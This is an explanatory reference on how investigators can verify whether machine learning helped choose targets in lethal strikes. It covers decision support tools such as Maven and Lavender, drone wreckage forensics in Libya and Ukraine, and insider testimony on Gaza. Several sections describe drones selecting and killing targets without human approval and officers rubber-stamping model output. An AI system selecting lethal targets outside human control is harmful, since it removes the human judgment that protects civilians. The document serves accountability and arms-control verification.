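# Verifying Whether Machine Learning Is Used in Lethal Targeting Decisions

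## What counts as machine learning in a targeting decision

Armed forces use machine learning to help choose what and whom to attack. Machine learning is software whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules written by a programmer. In a targeting headquarters, it may pick vehicles out of drone video or rank people by their resemblance to known fighters. Courts, journalists, treaty partners and the families of the dead have reasons to ask what part it played in a given attack, but the attack itself seldom shows this, because a missile does the same damage whether an analyst or a model proposed the target.

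*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces computer aids for military command to the 1970s, when they ran on intricate decision trees that experts built by hand. Developers have since moved from writing rules to training models on data, but products often contain both. In MetaConstellation, a data platform from the US software company Palantir, trained models detect and track objects in imagery, while a rule set by a user can trigger an alert to the operator. For example, machine learning could count the trucks parked beside a bridge, and an ordinary rule could raise an alert if there are more than three. Machine learning can also be simple. Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* includes logistic regression, a statistical method that can be run in a spreadsheet, among the tools that could help an army decide what to attack first.

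### The targeting process, step by step

US doctrine, *Joint Publication 3-60* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018), divides targeting into six phases, from the commander's objectives to damage assessment. Other forces divide the process differently, so it is easier to follow the tasks that most versions share. These tasks often overlap or happen out of order.

*Collection* gathers satellite and drone imagery, intercepted calls, radar returns and documents. Machine learning was introduced partly because of the volume of this material. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes an estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Models also filter sound, including one marketed by the company Primer that removes music and interference from intercepted audio, then translates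 and summarises the remaining Russian speech.

*Detection* finds and locates objects in that material, such as a launcher under trees. Much of it is done with computer vision, the branch of machine learning that recognises things in images. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has had machine vision in its targeting cycle since 2021 and has used it to identify targets in Iraq, Syria and Yemen.

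*Target nomination* means putting forward a person, building or object as a possible target. A model can do this by correlation, flagging people whose movements and contacts match those of existing suspects. Press reports describe Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza, in roughly these terms. Shoker and Dorsey write that large language models (the technology behind chatbots) helped to identify and prioritise targets in the 2026 war in Iran. The word "nomination" can be ambiguous in official papers because US doctrine uses it for two steps. Staff make a "target development nomination" when they first open a file on a possible target. Much later, component commanders nominate developed and validated targets for a period of strikes. An army could therefore truthfully state that officers nominated every target, meaning the later step, even if a model had opened most of the files.

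*Target verification* is the attacker's own check that a target is lawful. In the US process, most of this happens during validation, when a board or similar body tests each candidate against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. An earlier check by the intelligence agencies, called vetting, is optional and reserved for targets that carry a high risk of mistaken identity or that may have civilian uses. The commander does not have to accept the agencies' answer. Software can also speed up verification. The Pentagon says new tools, including a "civilian environment layer" for its main targeting platform, cut the time needed to validate information about civilian surroundings by 97 percent in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey object that nobody has independently confirmed the figure and that a faster check is not necessarily more accurate.

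*Legal and collateral-damage review* compares the target with the no-strike list, which includes hospitals, schools and religious sites, matches a weapon to it, and estimates the harm to people and property nearby. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out deciding on a strike by a numerical process alone. Vendors nonetheless market tools for this step. One US start-up advertised a chatbot, supposedly trained on military doctrine and the laws of war, that would help choose the munition for a given building.

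*Approval* belongs to a commander or a delegate and need not involve a model. But when the draft target list is longer than the available forces can strike, planners draw a cut line across it. A model that only sorts the list can therefore change which targets are struck without proposing any.

*Engagement* is the attack. Learned software may track a moving target or steer the weapon in the last stretch of flight. The Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones sells a "last mile" module meant to keep a drone on its target after jamming has cut the operator's link. *Damage assessment* follows, and models can help with that too. A target judged to have survived may go through the cycle again, so a wrong assessment can cause a second strike.

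In planned ("deliberate") targeting, staff do all this ahead of time. "Dynamic" targeting is for targets that turn up during the current period of operations, usually 24 hours, so staff have to fit the same work into whatever time there is. Under US doctrine, staff should in both cases keep an electronic target folder on each entity, with the intelligence, planning and legal material. Much of what an outside investigator wants to know should therefore be recorded in the military's own systems.

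### Decision support systems and autonomous weapons

The debate is mostly about two kinds of technology. An *AI decision support system* is software that uses machine learning to propose, rank or describe targets for people who then decide; it does not fire a weapon. An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish autonomous weapons from decision support systems by scope. They simplify the targeting cycle to four phases: setting goals, identifying targets, executing the mission and assessing the result. An autonomous weapon works only in the execution phase. Decision support can work in all four, although they think its use in setting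 goals is still more aspiration than practice. The weapon carries out a general choice that people made earlier, such as which type of vehicle to attack, whereas the support system informs someone's choice about a particular target. If the weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks unless something stops it, but the same mistake in a support system does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it.

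The same equipment can fall on either side of the boundary, depending on how it is used. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does. Settings, rules of engagement and orders determine which applies at a given time. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a support system can also become a de facto autonomous weapon, when the operator's oversight is nominal and recommendations are routinely approved. One cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking. The attack is then no longer under *human control*, meaning that a person makes an informed decision about it and has the time and power to refuse it. Treaty drafts and governments word that idea differently.

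Autonomy and machine learning are also separate properties. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) argues that autonomy is a set of functions that engineers can add to almost any weapon, from harmless ones such as route planning to deeply contested ones such as recognising faces. An anti-personnel mine attacks whoever steps on it but contains no learned software, so proving that a weapon acted on its own does not prove that machine learning chose the victim.

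Maven Smart System, the US military's targeting and command software, combines machine learning with ordinary software. Palantir built it, and it grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme founded in 2017. It fuses sensor and intelligence data on a single map; in 2024 the US command for the Middle East was feeding it data from 179 sources. Its machine learning includes vision models that mark possible targets in satellite and drone feeds with a yellow box, and language models that answer typed questions and search for patterns across thousands of detections. Much of the rest is data integration, maps and workflow. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, as CSIS describe them, a user works in one interface to select a detected target, compare the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. Ordinary arithmetic could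 produce that comparison. A target that an analyst found in a captured document could pass through the same screens as one that a model detected, so knowing that Maven was used is not enough to tell whether a model helped find the target.

### Four claims about a strike

"AI was used in the strike" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not help establish another. The scheme below is this reference's own, not one from law or doctrine. It relies on the *strike record*, the stored data on one attack that show what the operator saw, what the software proposed, who approved the attack, and when.

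| Claim | What would prove it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| **Presence**: the system was in use in the campaign | An official statement, contract or credible user placing it with the forces involved | Records showing that those forces had no access to it at the time |
| **Contribution**: it helped produce this target | A target folder or strike record containing a model's output from before the approval | A complete folder in which every step traces back to people or to rule-based software |
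| **Reliance**: people approved the target because of it | Reasons, screens and timings showing that the reviewers had, or used, nothing else of weight | Other evidence that the reviewers examined and that would have carried the approval alone |
| **Machine engagement**: the weapon chose the target with no person approving | Weapon logs showing selection and attack without an operator's command for that target | An authentic, time-stamped command for that target from an identified operator before the attack |

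Presence is the easiest of these to establish and the least informative about any one strike. More than 100,000 personnel use Maven Smart System (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and the Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier data-analysis systems (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Once most of the work runs through one platform, its presence in a US campaign can almost be assumed.

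Whether machine learning contributed to a targeting decision is a question about the file on that particular target, which usually only the military and its contractors hold. Someone who worked on that target can testify to whether it contributed, but a member of the same unit who worked only on other targets can show only that it likely did.

Reliance is even harder to prove because it is a causal claim that these people would not have approved this target without the software's output. Even a complete log may not settle it. Ten seconds between the proposal and the approval could mean that the officer approved it without checking, or that she had studied the building for an hour the day before. Machine engagement at least involves a physical weapon that may have left debris, but proving it still requires evidence about what communication, if any, took place between the weapon and an operator.

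If a targeting decision relies on machine learning, then machine learning contributes to it, and if machine learning contributes, it is present. The reverse does not hold, because machine learning can be present without contributing and can contribute without being relied on. Machine engagement is independent of the other three and can occur or not in any of these cases.

In a hypothetical case, an army attacks a warehouse. Its headquarters has run a machine-learning system throughout the campaign, so presence is true. A week earlier, a vision model in that system detected unusual truck traffic at the site, which led an analyst to open a target folder, so contribution is true. The officer who approves the strike sets the model's output aside and acts on an informant's photographs of rockets in the building, which would have been enough by themselves, so reliance is false. The army sends two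 armed drones. The first hits the warehouse on her order, so machine engagement is false for that strike. Jamming cuts the link to the second, which switches to a preset mode, selects a truck leaving the yard and destroys it, so machine engagement is true for the truck.

A reporter holding the software contract could correctly write that the army used AI in the operation, and the army could correctly reply that an officer approved the warehouse as a target based on human intelligence. Neither statement covers the driver of the truck. If the photographs had been too blurred to use and the officer had gone by the model's output instead, the answer on reliance would change from no to yes, but the site would look the same. These questions also need separate answers for a real strike, such as the one on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026.

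### Two meanings of verification

"Verification" has two established meanings here. Target verification, the step described above, is a legal duty of the attacker. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) examines what that duty requires when the weapon selects the target. Compliance verification means that outsiders check whether a state is keeping a promise or treaty, such as a promise of human control of the kind states have discussed in Geneva since 2014.

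Human approval of an attack and the lawfulness of its target are separate tests, and a state can pass one and fail the other. An army that has promised human approval of every attack breaks that promise if a drone correctly identifies a tank and destroys it without that approval, even if the tank was a lawful target. An army can also keep the promise, with a named officer approving each strike, and still bomb a clinic because nobody checked the address.

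### Why software is hard to inspect

Compliance verification developed around objects that inspectors could count or measure. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and the two looked the same from outside. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads with a detector. For civil nuclear programmes, the International Atomic Energy Agency can use a wider set of methods, all of which depend on physical material being present somewhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists these methods as accounting for declared material, on-site inspection, remote surveillance, environmental sampling and satellite imagery.

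Targeting software gives inspectors very little physical evidence to examine. Uranium enrichment needs cascades of centrifuges, but autonomy is mainly code. Kallenborn (2025) points out in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that it may be only a setting on a weapon that otherwise works by remote control. Decision-support software is even less visible because no part of it travels to the target. It can run in a distant data centre or, as with Palantir's Titan, in the back of an army truck.

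Owners can also change a weapon's software faster than inspectors can return. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024), a physicist who has worked on disarmament since the 1980s, notes that even if inspectors read the control program and found nothing prohibited, the owner could load a different version soon after they left. A working paper by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2018) observed that a weapon that already finds, tracks and ranks targets, and needs only human approval to attack, might become fully autonomous with a simple software change. A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be easier to check, because most have no room for a crew. Altmann would prefer such a ban but considers it out of reach because around 40 countries already own armed drones.

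Inspectors would probably not get to read the software. Altmann expects armed forces to reject software inspection as much too intrusive, with some reason. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), which is about limits on the training of advanced AI, describes a general problem in arms control, which is that the access that reassures one side can also expose the other side's weaknesses. The problem is smaller for missile silos because they are large, fixed and distinguishable from a distance. It is worse for a targeting system, since anyone who learns how the system ranks targets also learns what its owner can see and tends to miss. Even full access might not settle the matter. Fujimoto and Benz judge that methods for working out what a trained model does from its internal structure are not yet mature enough to give evidence that experts in general would accept.

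These obstacles apply mostly to inspection in advance, which has to establish what a system could do. Altmann and Kallenborn would both check what it did in a particular attack, which is a narrower question. Altmann would have armies keep sealed strike records and give inspectors only a *hash* of each, a short code computed from the file. The code changes if the file changes, but it doesn't reveal the file's content. This method needs the army's cooperation, while Kallenborn's can begin without it, by examining drones that fall on the battlefield and how they behaved before they fell.

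## Examining drone wreckage and drone behaviour

A drone that selects its own target without a radio link has to carry its own camera, processor and trained model. Some of that equipment may survive the crash, and whoever controls the area can collect it without the attacker's consent.

### What a recovered drone can show

Investigators usually begin by listing the motor, camera, satellite-navigation module, radio equipment and circuit boards, and tracing them through the makers' markings. Groups such as Conflict Armament Research, which documents weapons in war zones, have done this for years. This work mostly helps answer questions about supply, such as how a US processor reached a Russian factory.

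The radio receiver and the AI chip, a processor suited to running trained models on live video, bear more directly on who chose the target. A drone without a receiver cannot receive commands after launch, and Kallenborn counts a missing receiver as strong evidence that the drone operated autonomously. He counts a missing AI chip as strong evidence that it could not have. Finding a chip does little to show who chose the target, because the chip may only help the drone home in on something an operator picked.

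A drone's storage and logs can reveal its routes, take-off and landing points, photographs and video, according to *Drone forensics* (Mistry and Sanghvi, 2021), a guide for police. The most valuable evidence about targeting would be a time-stamped command from an operator, or a log complete enough to show that none arrived. *Drone Forensics*, published by JAPCC, a NATO-accredited air power centre, advises examining the remote controller and mobile device as well as the drone, but in a war the attacker normally keeps both devices.

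If the memory is readable, examiners can also study the firmware (the built-in program that runs the hardware) and any trained models. A model that detects objects often comes with a list of the classes it can recognise, such as "truck" or "person". The list alone does not prove that the drone attacks trucks, because the model might only draw boxes around objects on an operator's screen. Examiners have to follow the code from detection to steering and check whether it waits for a person's command first.

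Encryption can keep examiners from reading a drone's logs, images and code, but they can still see that a receiver is missing. But a self-destruct charge or the warhead can destroy the hardware, so the best specimens are often drones that failed to explode. Antennas are small and break off, so showing that a drone never had one requires a fairly intact wreck, or several of the same type. Kallenborn adds that examiners can compare a commercial drone with reference copies of its known parts and software, which they lack for military models.

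### Checking use instead of production

Kallenborn's essay grew out of a longer article, Kallenborn and Plichta's *Sherlock Drone*, in the journal of the British defence institute RUSI. He prefers checking use to checking production because a simple autonomous weapon needs only basic programming. Hobbyists, for example, have built paintball turrets that find and shoot at people by themselves. He proposes that other states punish violations, which he expects to discourage the worst uses but not stop all of them. The war in Ukraine provides plenty of drones to examine, since each side has fielded more than a million and loses them in large numbers.

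He gives three indicators for drones still in flight. If a drone reacts to a change faster than a person could, software probably made the decision. If hundreds attack together, there are unlikely to be enough operators to steer each one. If the drones change course or regroup in response to events, they are not just following a stored route.

Each indicator has a less alarming explanation. A drone may react quickly because it is tracking a target that its operator has already locked. A large group may be flying to coordinates that staff entered before launch, an exception Kallenborn acknowledges. Adaptation is better evidence against a stored route, but investigators still have to rule out that an operator sent new instructions.

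Custody of the wreckage is also a problem, because the side under attack usually collects it and has an interest in what the examination finds. A neutral inspectorate could reduce this problem, but none has been available in the cases so far.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known allegation that an autonomous weapon attacked people comes from Libya. In March 2020 the UN-recognised Government of National Accord, with Turkish support, began an offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar. The Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored UN sanctions on the country, described the offensive in its final report. It sent the report to the Security Council with its *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on the Red Cross's website, reprints the passage and some of the argument that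 followed.

According to the Panel, uncrewed combat aircraft "or" lethal autonomous weapons hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. It gave the Kargu-2 as an example of the autonomous weapons and also mentioned other loitering munitions (drones that wait over an area and then dive on a target). The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that explodes on its target. The Panel said the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this "fire, forget and find".

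The wording does not establish that a robot hunted people on its own for the first time, although many news reports read it that way. The "or" leaves open which machine carried out which attack. A weapon that does not require a data link may still have been connected to an operator through one. The Panel did not state that a Kargu-2 killed anyone, as the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) noted. The "significant casualties" the Panel mentioned seem to be the Pantsir air-defence systems of Haftar's forces, because the phrase directly follows a reference to those systems, though the technology site The Verge took the casualties to be Haftar's troops.

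The evidence was thin. Aviation Week's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* reported that a footnote attributed the claim to one confidential source. The French military site Theatrum Belli pointed out that fighting and the pandemic had forced the Panel to work mostly remotely, from testimony and social media. It argued that without equipment to intercept the drones' radio traffic, the Panel could hardly have known that they flew without an operator.

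Turkey denied the allegation. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes Ismail Demir, then head of the country's defence industry agency, as saying that "issuing the final order works very clearly" in the Turkish system. EurAsian Times reported that the chief executive of STM, the state-owned manufacturer, said an operator has to press a button. Neither statement settles the matter. Demir described the procedures of the Turkish Armed Forces, but the Panel was writing about an offensive by Libyan forces. Kallenborn also notes that Demir acknowledged Turkish platforms could field the technology, and STM advertised on-board machine learning for use against vehicles and people.

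Experts drew different conclusions from the same paragraphs. Kallenborn told The Verge that the report "heavily implies" autonomous use. Jack McDonald of King's College London said the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but "we don't necessarily know if it was". He added that the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which made it hard to attribute the casualties to one weapon.

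The Kargu-2's design makes the case hard to re-examine. An operator can fly it by hand or let it steer by machine vision, and Kallenborn says it looks the same either way. A recovered Kargu-2 should contain both a receiver and a processor, whichever mode it was in. Investigators could establish what happened only from its settings and logs, a recording of the radio traffic, or testimony from its operators. The Panel's report is reasonable evidence that the Kargu-2 was present, but it does not prove that the drone engaged targets autonomously.

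### Russian drones in Ukraine

Investigators in Ukraine have had far more evidence to examine. In June 2025 HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, disclosed the components of the V2U, a Russian attack drone. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes HUR's claim that the V2U can "autonomously search for and select targets". Its computer was a Chinese board built around a Jetson Orin, a small module for robots and computer vision made by the US company Nvidia. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* describes a single satellite-navigation module, which suggests that the designers expected jamming. It also describes stored photographs of the terrain, which the drone presumably compared with its camera's view to navigate.

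United24 Media reported that these early V2Us also had a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, through which an operator could take manual control. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, published in April 2026, reports that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems, while those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external communication system. It concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system.

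CSIS also relies on the drones' behaviour, which is weaker evidence. In May 2025 seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. CSIS interprets this as target selection by the group. But the drones recovered over the following two months still had modems, so an operator watching the video could perhaps have redirected the seven. The same behaviour would be much harder to explain that way in the later version, which has no modem. CSIS also suggests that V2Us recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, but says this is an inference.

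The Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood, shows how one type of drone can change category. According to CSIS, all the mass-produced versions have some machine vision. The operator locks onto a target, and the drone follows that patch of contrast and movement even if jamming cuts the link. It cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor. On 1 July 2026, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, reported a Molniya that had attacked without any control antenna. InternetUA's *Це поганий знак* (2026) ("This is a bad sign") quotes him saying that it carried only a camera and a computer, an arrangement already seen in the V2U.

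Five days later a Molniya exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The New York Times investigated, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the newspaper's evidence:

- The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals.
- The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator.
- They contained Jetson Orin modules.
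- Ukrainian specialists could read the module's contents because nobody had encrypted them. They found terrain images and code that, they said, showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

These findings support one another. The missing antennas suggest that the drone could not receive commands, and the radio silence suggests that it sent no video for an operator to act on. The code gives a positive reason to think that the drone could choose its own targets. Evidence of that kind was missing in Libya.

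The evidence still has gaps. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two other drones from the attacks, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). But the account of the code still depends on the Ukrainian side. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. The CSIS report on the V2U had already mentioned "civilian casualties", but that may mean people who were wounded rather than killed.

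Even if every finding is right, people could still disagree about what the drone decided. The Insider reports that operators had sent it to that petrol station, and that software trained to recognise propane tanks then chose the object to hit. The drone never got there because it failed to steer around a nearby building. One view is that the target was the station, so a person chose it and the software only picked the point of impact. The other is that the target was a tank, which the software chose without human approval, making this machine engagement. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) takes the second view and contrasts the drone with "last-mile" systems, in which an operator has already selected the object. The second view seems better, since no operator saw what was at the station as the drone approached. The drone's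 instructions could test this further, especially how wide an area it was to search and what it would do if it found no tank.

Other weapons show why the module alone proves so little. In 2025 Ukrainian specialists found a Jetson in a version of the Shahed, the Iranian-designed long-range drone. United24 Media reports that the drone also carried a video encoder that may have served live transmission, an antenna array to resist jamming and a programmable chip. With those parts the drone might find its own target or send pictures to someone who does. In August 2026 HUR reported another Jetson in the S-71M cruise missile. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group, identified one in the Lancet-3, a Russian loitering munition, and wrote that it lets the drone seek and track objects autonomously. But in the attack sequence CSIS describes, people on the ground select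 the target. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of Lancet strikes on fast-moving sea drones told CSIS that the final manoeuvres looked like a human pilot's.

The absence of a processor can be stronger evidence than its presence. Kronshtadt, the maker of Russia's large Orion drone, advertised AI support for its operators and a path to greater autonomy. Specialists who examined downed Orions found none of the advanced computing hardware that on-board AI normally requires, and CSIS concludes that the Orion is a conventionally piloted aircraft with some automated help. This fits Kallenborn's rule, but the wreckage doesn't show what software runs on the operator's workstation on the ground.

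Nearly all of this evidence comes from Ukrainian examinations of Russian weapons. Comparable public teardowns of Ukrainian drones are hard to find. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently. Russia presumably holds wreckage from those trials, but any account it gave of that wreckage would need the same caution as Ukraine's accounts.

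### How much one part should change the estimate

An example with invented numbers shows how strongly a single finding can indicate that a drone selected its own targets. Suppose investigators have 1,000 downed drones and believe, before opening them, that 20 percent selected their own targets. That makes 200 autonomous drones and 800 others. Suppose 95 percent of the autonomous drones carry an AI chip, as do 50 percent of the others, which use it for navigation or for homing on a target that an operator has locked. Suppose 30 percent of the autonomous drones have no receiver, compared with 1 percent of the others. The chance that a drone with a given feature is autonomous is the number of autonomous drones with that feature divided by the total number of drones with it.

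| Finding | Autonomous drones (of 200) | Other drones (of 800) | Chance that the drone is autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip | 190 | 400 | 32% |
| No AI chip | 10 | 400 | 2% |
| No receiver, if 1% of the others lack one | 60 | 8 | 88% |
| No receiver, if 10% of the others lack one | 60 | 80 | 43% |

Finding a chip raises the estimated probability that the drone chose its own target only from 20 to 32 percent, because so many ordinary drones have one. The absence of a chip nearly rules autonomy out. A missing receiver raises the estimate to 88 percent, but this assumes that almost all ordinary drones have a receiver. Drones that fly to fixed coordinates do not need one. If they are common enough that 10 percent of ordinary drones lack a receiver, the estimate falls to 43 percent.

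How much it helps to find a chip as well depends on how the 80 other drones without a receiver navigate. Of the 60 autonomous drones without a receiver, 57 would have a chip if the 95 percent rate still holds. If most of the 80 others use satellite signals and only 8 have a chip, then 57 of the 65 drones with a chip and no receiver are autonomous, or 88 percent. If the others match the ground to stored photographs, as the V2U apparently does, perhaps 76 have a chip. Then 57 of 133 are autonomous, which is 43 percent again, so the chip has added nothing. Investigators would then need the software, and encryption may prevent them from reading it.

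### What the wreckage leaves out

All of this evidence concerns machine engagement and is of almost no help in establishing whether an AI decision support system proposed the target earlier. Somebody put the Zaporizhzhia petrol station into a drone's instructions. That person may have found it on a map, received it from an informant or taken it from a list that a model had ranked, and the drone would have carried the same destination in each case. The evidence of why that person chose it is in the headquarters' files and the memories of the people who worked there.

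## Insider testimony and the reporting on Gaza

People who work in a targeting headquarters can describe how targets are chosen, which wreckage cannot show. Some Israeli intelligence officers have done so for the war in Gaza, speaking anonymously to Yuval Abraham, a journalist who published two investigations in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew-language sister site, Local Call. The investigations described three systems. The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group in Gaza. Where's Daddy? tracks people already on a target list and alerts an officer when they enter their family home.

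If the sources are right, the Gospel and Lavender are AI decision support systems. Where's Daddy? may not be one, because an ordinary rule that compares a phone's location with an address could produce its alerts.

### Who spoke and what they could have seen

+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published on 30 November 2023, introduced the Gospel to most readers. It relied on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, including people from military intelligence and the air force who had taken part in operations in Gaza. At least one had worked in the Targets Administrative Division, which the army created in 2019 to produce targets faster with AI. He said staff followed a checklist and had no time to study a target in depth. Other sources drew mainly on their experience of earlier wars. One security official knew first-hand how the army used to treat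 the homes of junior Hamas members, but qualified his account of the current rules with "To my understanding".

The sources for +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) were closer to the events. All six were intelligence officers who had served in the current war and were directly involved in using AI to generate targets. The article identifies five of them by letter. It also quotes unlabeled sources, who may be the same people.

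| Source | Post, as reported | What the source could know first-hand |
|---|---|---|
| B. | Senior officer in a target operation room who used Lavender | How he checked names, and the pressure to find more |
| A. | Officer in a target operation room | How officers tracked people to their homes, and how many civilian deaths the rules allowed |
| C. | Intelligence officer who used several automated programs | Which bombs the army used on junior suspects |
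| D. and E. | Intelligence officers | The limits on civilian deaths |
| No letter | Worked with the team that trained Lavender | Whose data went into the training |
| No letter | Could add names to the tracking software | How he added about 1,200 people on his own initiative |

The article does not identify any of them as a legal adviser or an operational commander, so they may not have seen every check a target went through after they passed it on.

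The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) draws on the same six accounts, which Abraham shared with the newspaper before publication, so it does not independently confirm them. The Guardian's own sources on earlier wars said that officers used to discuss each human target and have a legal adviser sign it off. Their statements support the claim that practice changed but add no new witness to Lavender.

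The two articles also disagree about who described the 20-second check. +972 attributes the description to B., the same officer it quotes as saying that "the machine did it coldly", whereas the Guardian attributes it to "another Lavender user". Abraham did the interviews, so his attribution in +972 is probably right. If so, the 20-second figure, the best known in the debate, comes from one officer describing his own work.

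### What officers had already said in public

The military had publicized some of this before the investigations appeared. On 2 November 2023 its spokesperson said that the Gospel used automatic tools to "produce targets at a fast pace". The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uses AI to strike over 11,000 terror target in Gaza* (2023) quoted a senior intelligence official who credited the army's target bank with those strikes. The official was describing the combined work of software and hundreds of intelligence officers, though the headline credited AI. By December, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), the military said it used AI to select many targets in real time. The broadcaster's paraphrase goes further than anything the military has said since.

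The most quoted number comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff. In a 2023 interview with the news site Ynet, which +972 quotes, he said the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new system produced 100 a day during the war of May 2021. He was comparing a slow year with a wartime peak. The second rate is 730 times the first, but the 2021 war lasted 11 days, enough for about 1,100 targets at that rate. In an earlier speech, which JNS reported, he said the targets centre now identified in a month or two what had once taken a year, which is only 6 to 12 times as fast. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the software, since the new division also had hundreds of staff.

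Daily Alert (2023), a news digest, summarised a report that gave another pre-war figure, that the army could confirm a new target in three minutes instead of 24 hours. This makes a short review more believable, although three minutes is nine times as long as the 20 seconds B. reported.

The best corroboration for the reporting on Lavender is a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. The speaker, introduced as "Col. Yoav", commanded the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence unit. +972 obtained slides and footage of the lecture, in which he described a system that learns the features of known militants and ranks other Palestinians by their resemblance to them, after which staff choose a cut-off. He said the army first used it in May 2021, when it helped find commanders of Hamas missile squads, and stressed that people made the final decisions.

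He did not name Lavender. +972's sources said the army developed Lavender for the current war, so he may have been describing a predecessor or a different tool. The lecture still shows that the unit had built a system of this kind and used it on people in Gaza. *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book that five sources in the unit attributed to its commander, describes a similar design. The book's examples of suspicious features include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

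### The claims about Lavender and the military's reply

According to the insiders, Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100. Anyone above the cut-off became a potential target. For about the first two weeks, it was only an auxiliary tool. Intelligence staff then manually checked a random sample of several hundred of its selections and found that it had correctly identified Hamas affiliation in 90 percent of cases. After that, the sources said, the army approved its lists for general use against junior suspects. Four of the six sources said it marked some 37,000 people, a figure B. described as its peak.

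The sources said the protocol then required only one check on a junior suspect's identity, which was whether the person was a man. The army assumed that any woman on the list was a mistake, because the armed groups' military wings have no women. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each check and did dozens a day. An estimate of civilian harm followed, and two sources described a fixed limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior suspect.

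The IDF (Israel Defense Forces) told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and did not contain a list of people confirmed as eligible for attack. The IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict who is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful, and require an assessment of the expected civilian harm for each target. UPI (2024) reported that a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended the use of Lavender four days after the articles appeared. Neither side therefore disputes that Lavender exists or that analysts used it.

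### Where the accounts conflict

The accounts conflict most sharply over whether Lavender makes predictions about people. Col. Yoav's lecture is hard to reconcile with the military's denial, unless the army had stopped using the system he described. Elliott's April 2024 essay, *Expedient or Reckless?*, falls between the two accounts. He suggests that people specify the attributes of a Hamas member and the software finds everyone who fits. If staff wrote those attributes by hand, Lavender would be closer to a search filter than to machine learning. But the insider who worked with the training team said that the training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A hand-written filter would not need training data, so his testimony is evidence that Lavender uses machine learning.

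The accounts also conflict over who approves strikes. The military says that operational commanders, not intelligence analysts, approve them. One of +972's intelligence sources said that they had personally authorised the bombing of "hundreds" of homes. The source may have meant only that they approved the homes as targets, which would reduce the conflict but not remove it.

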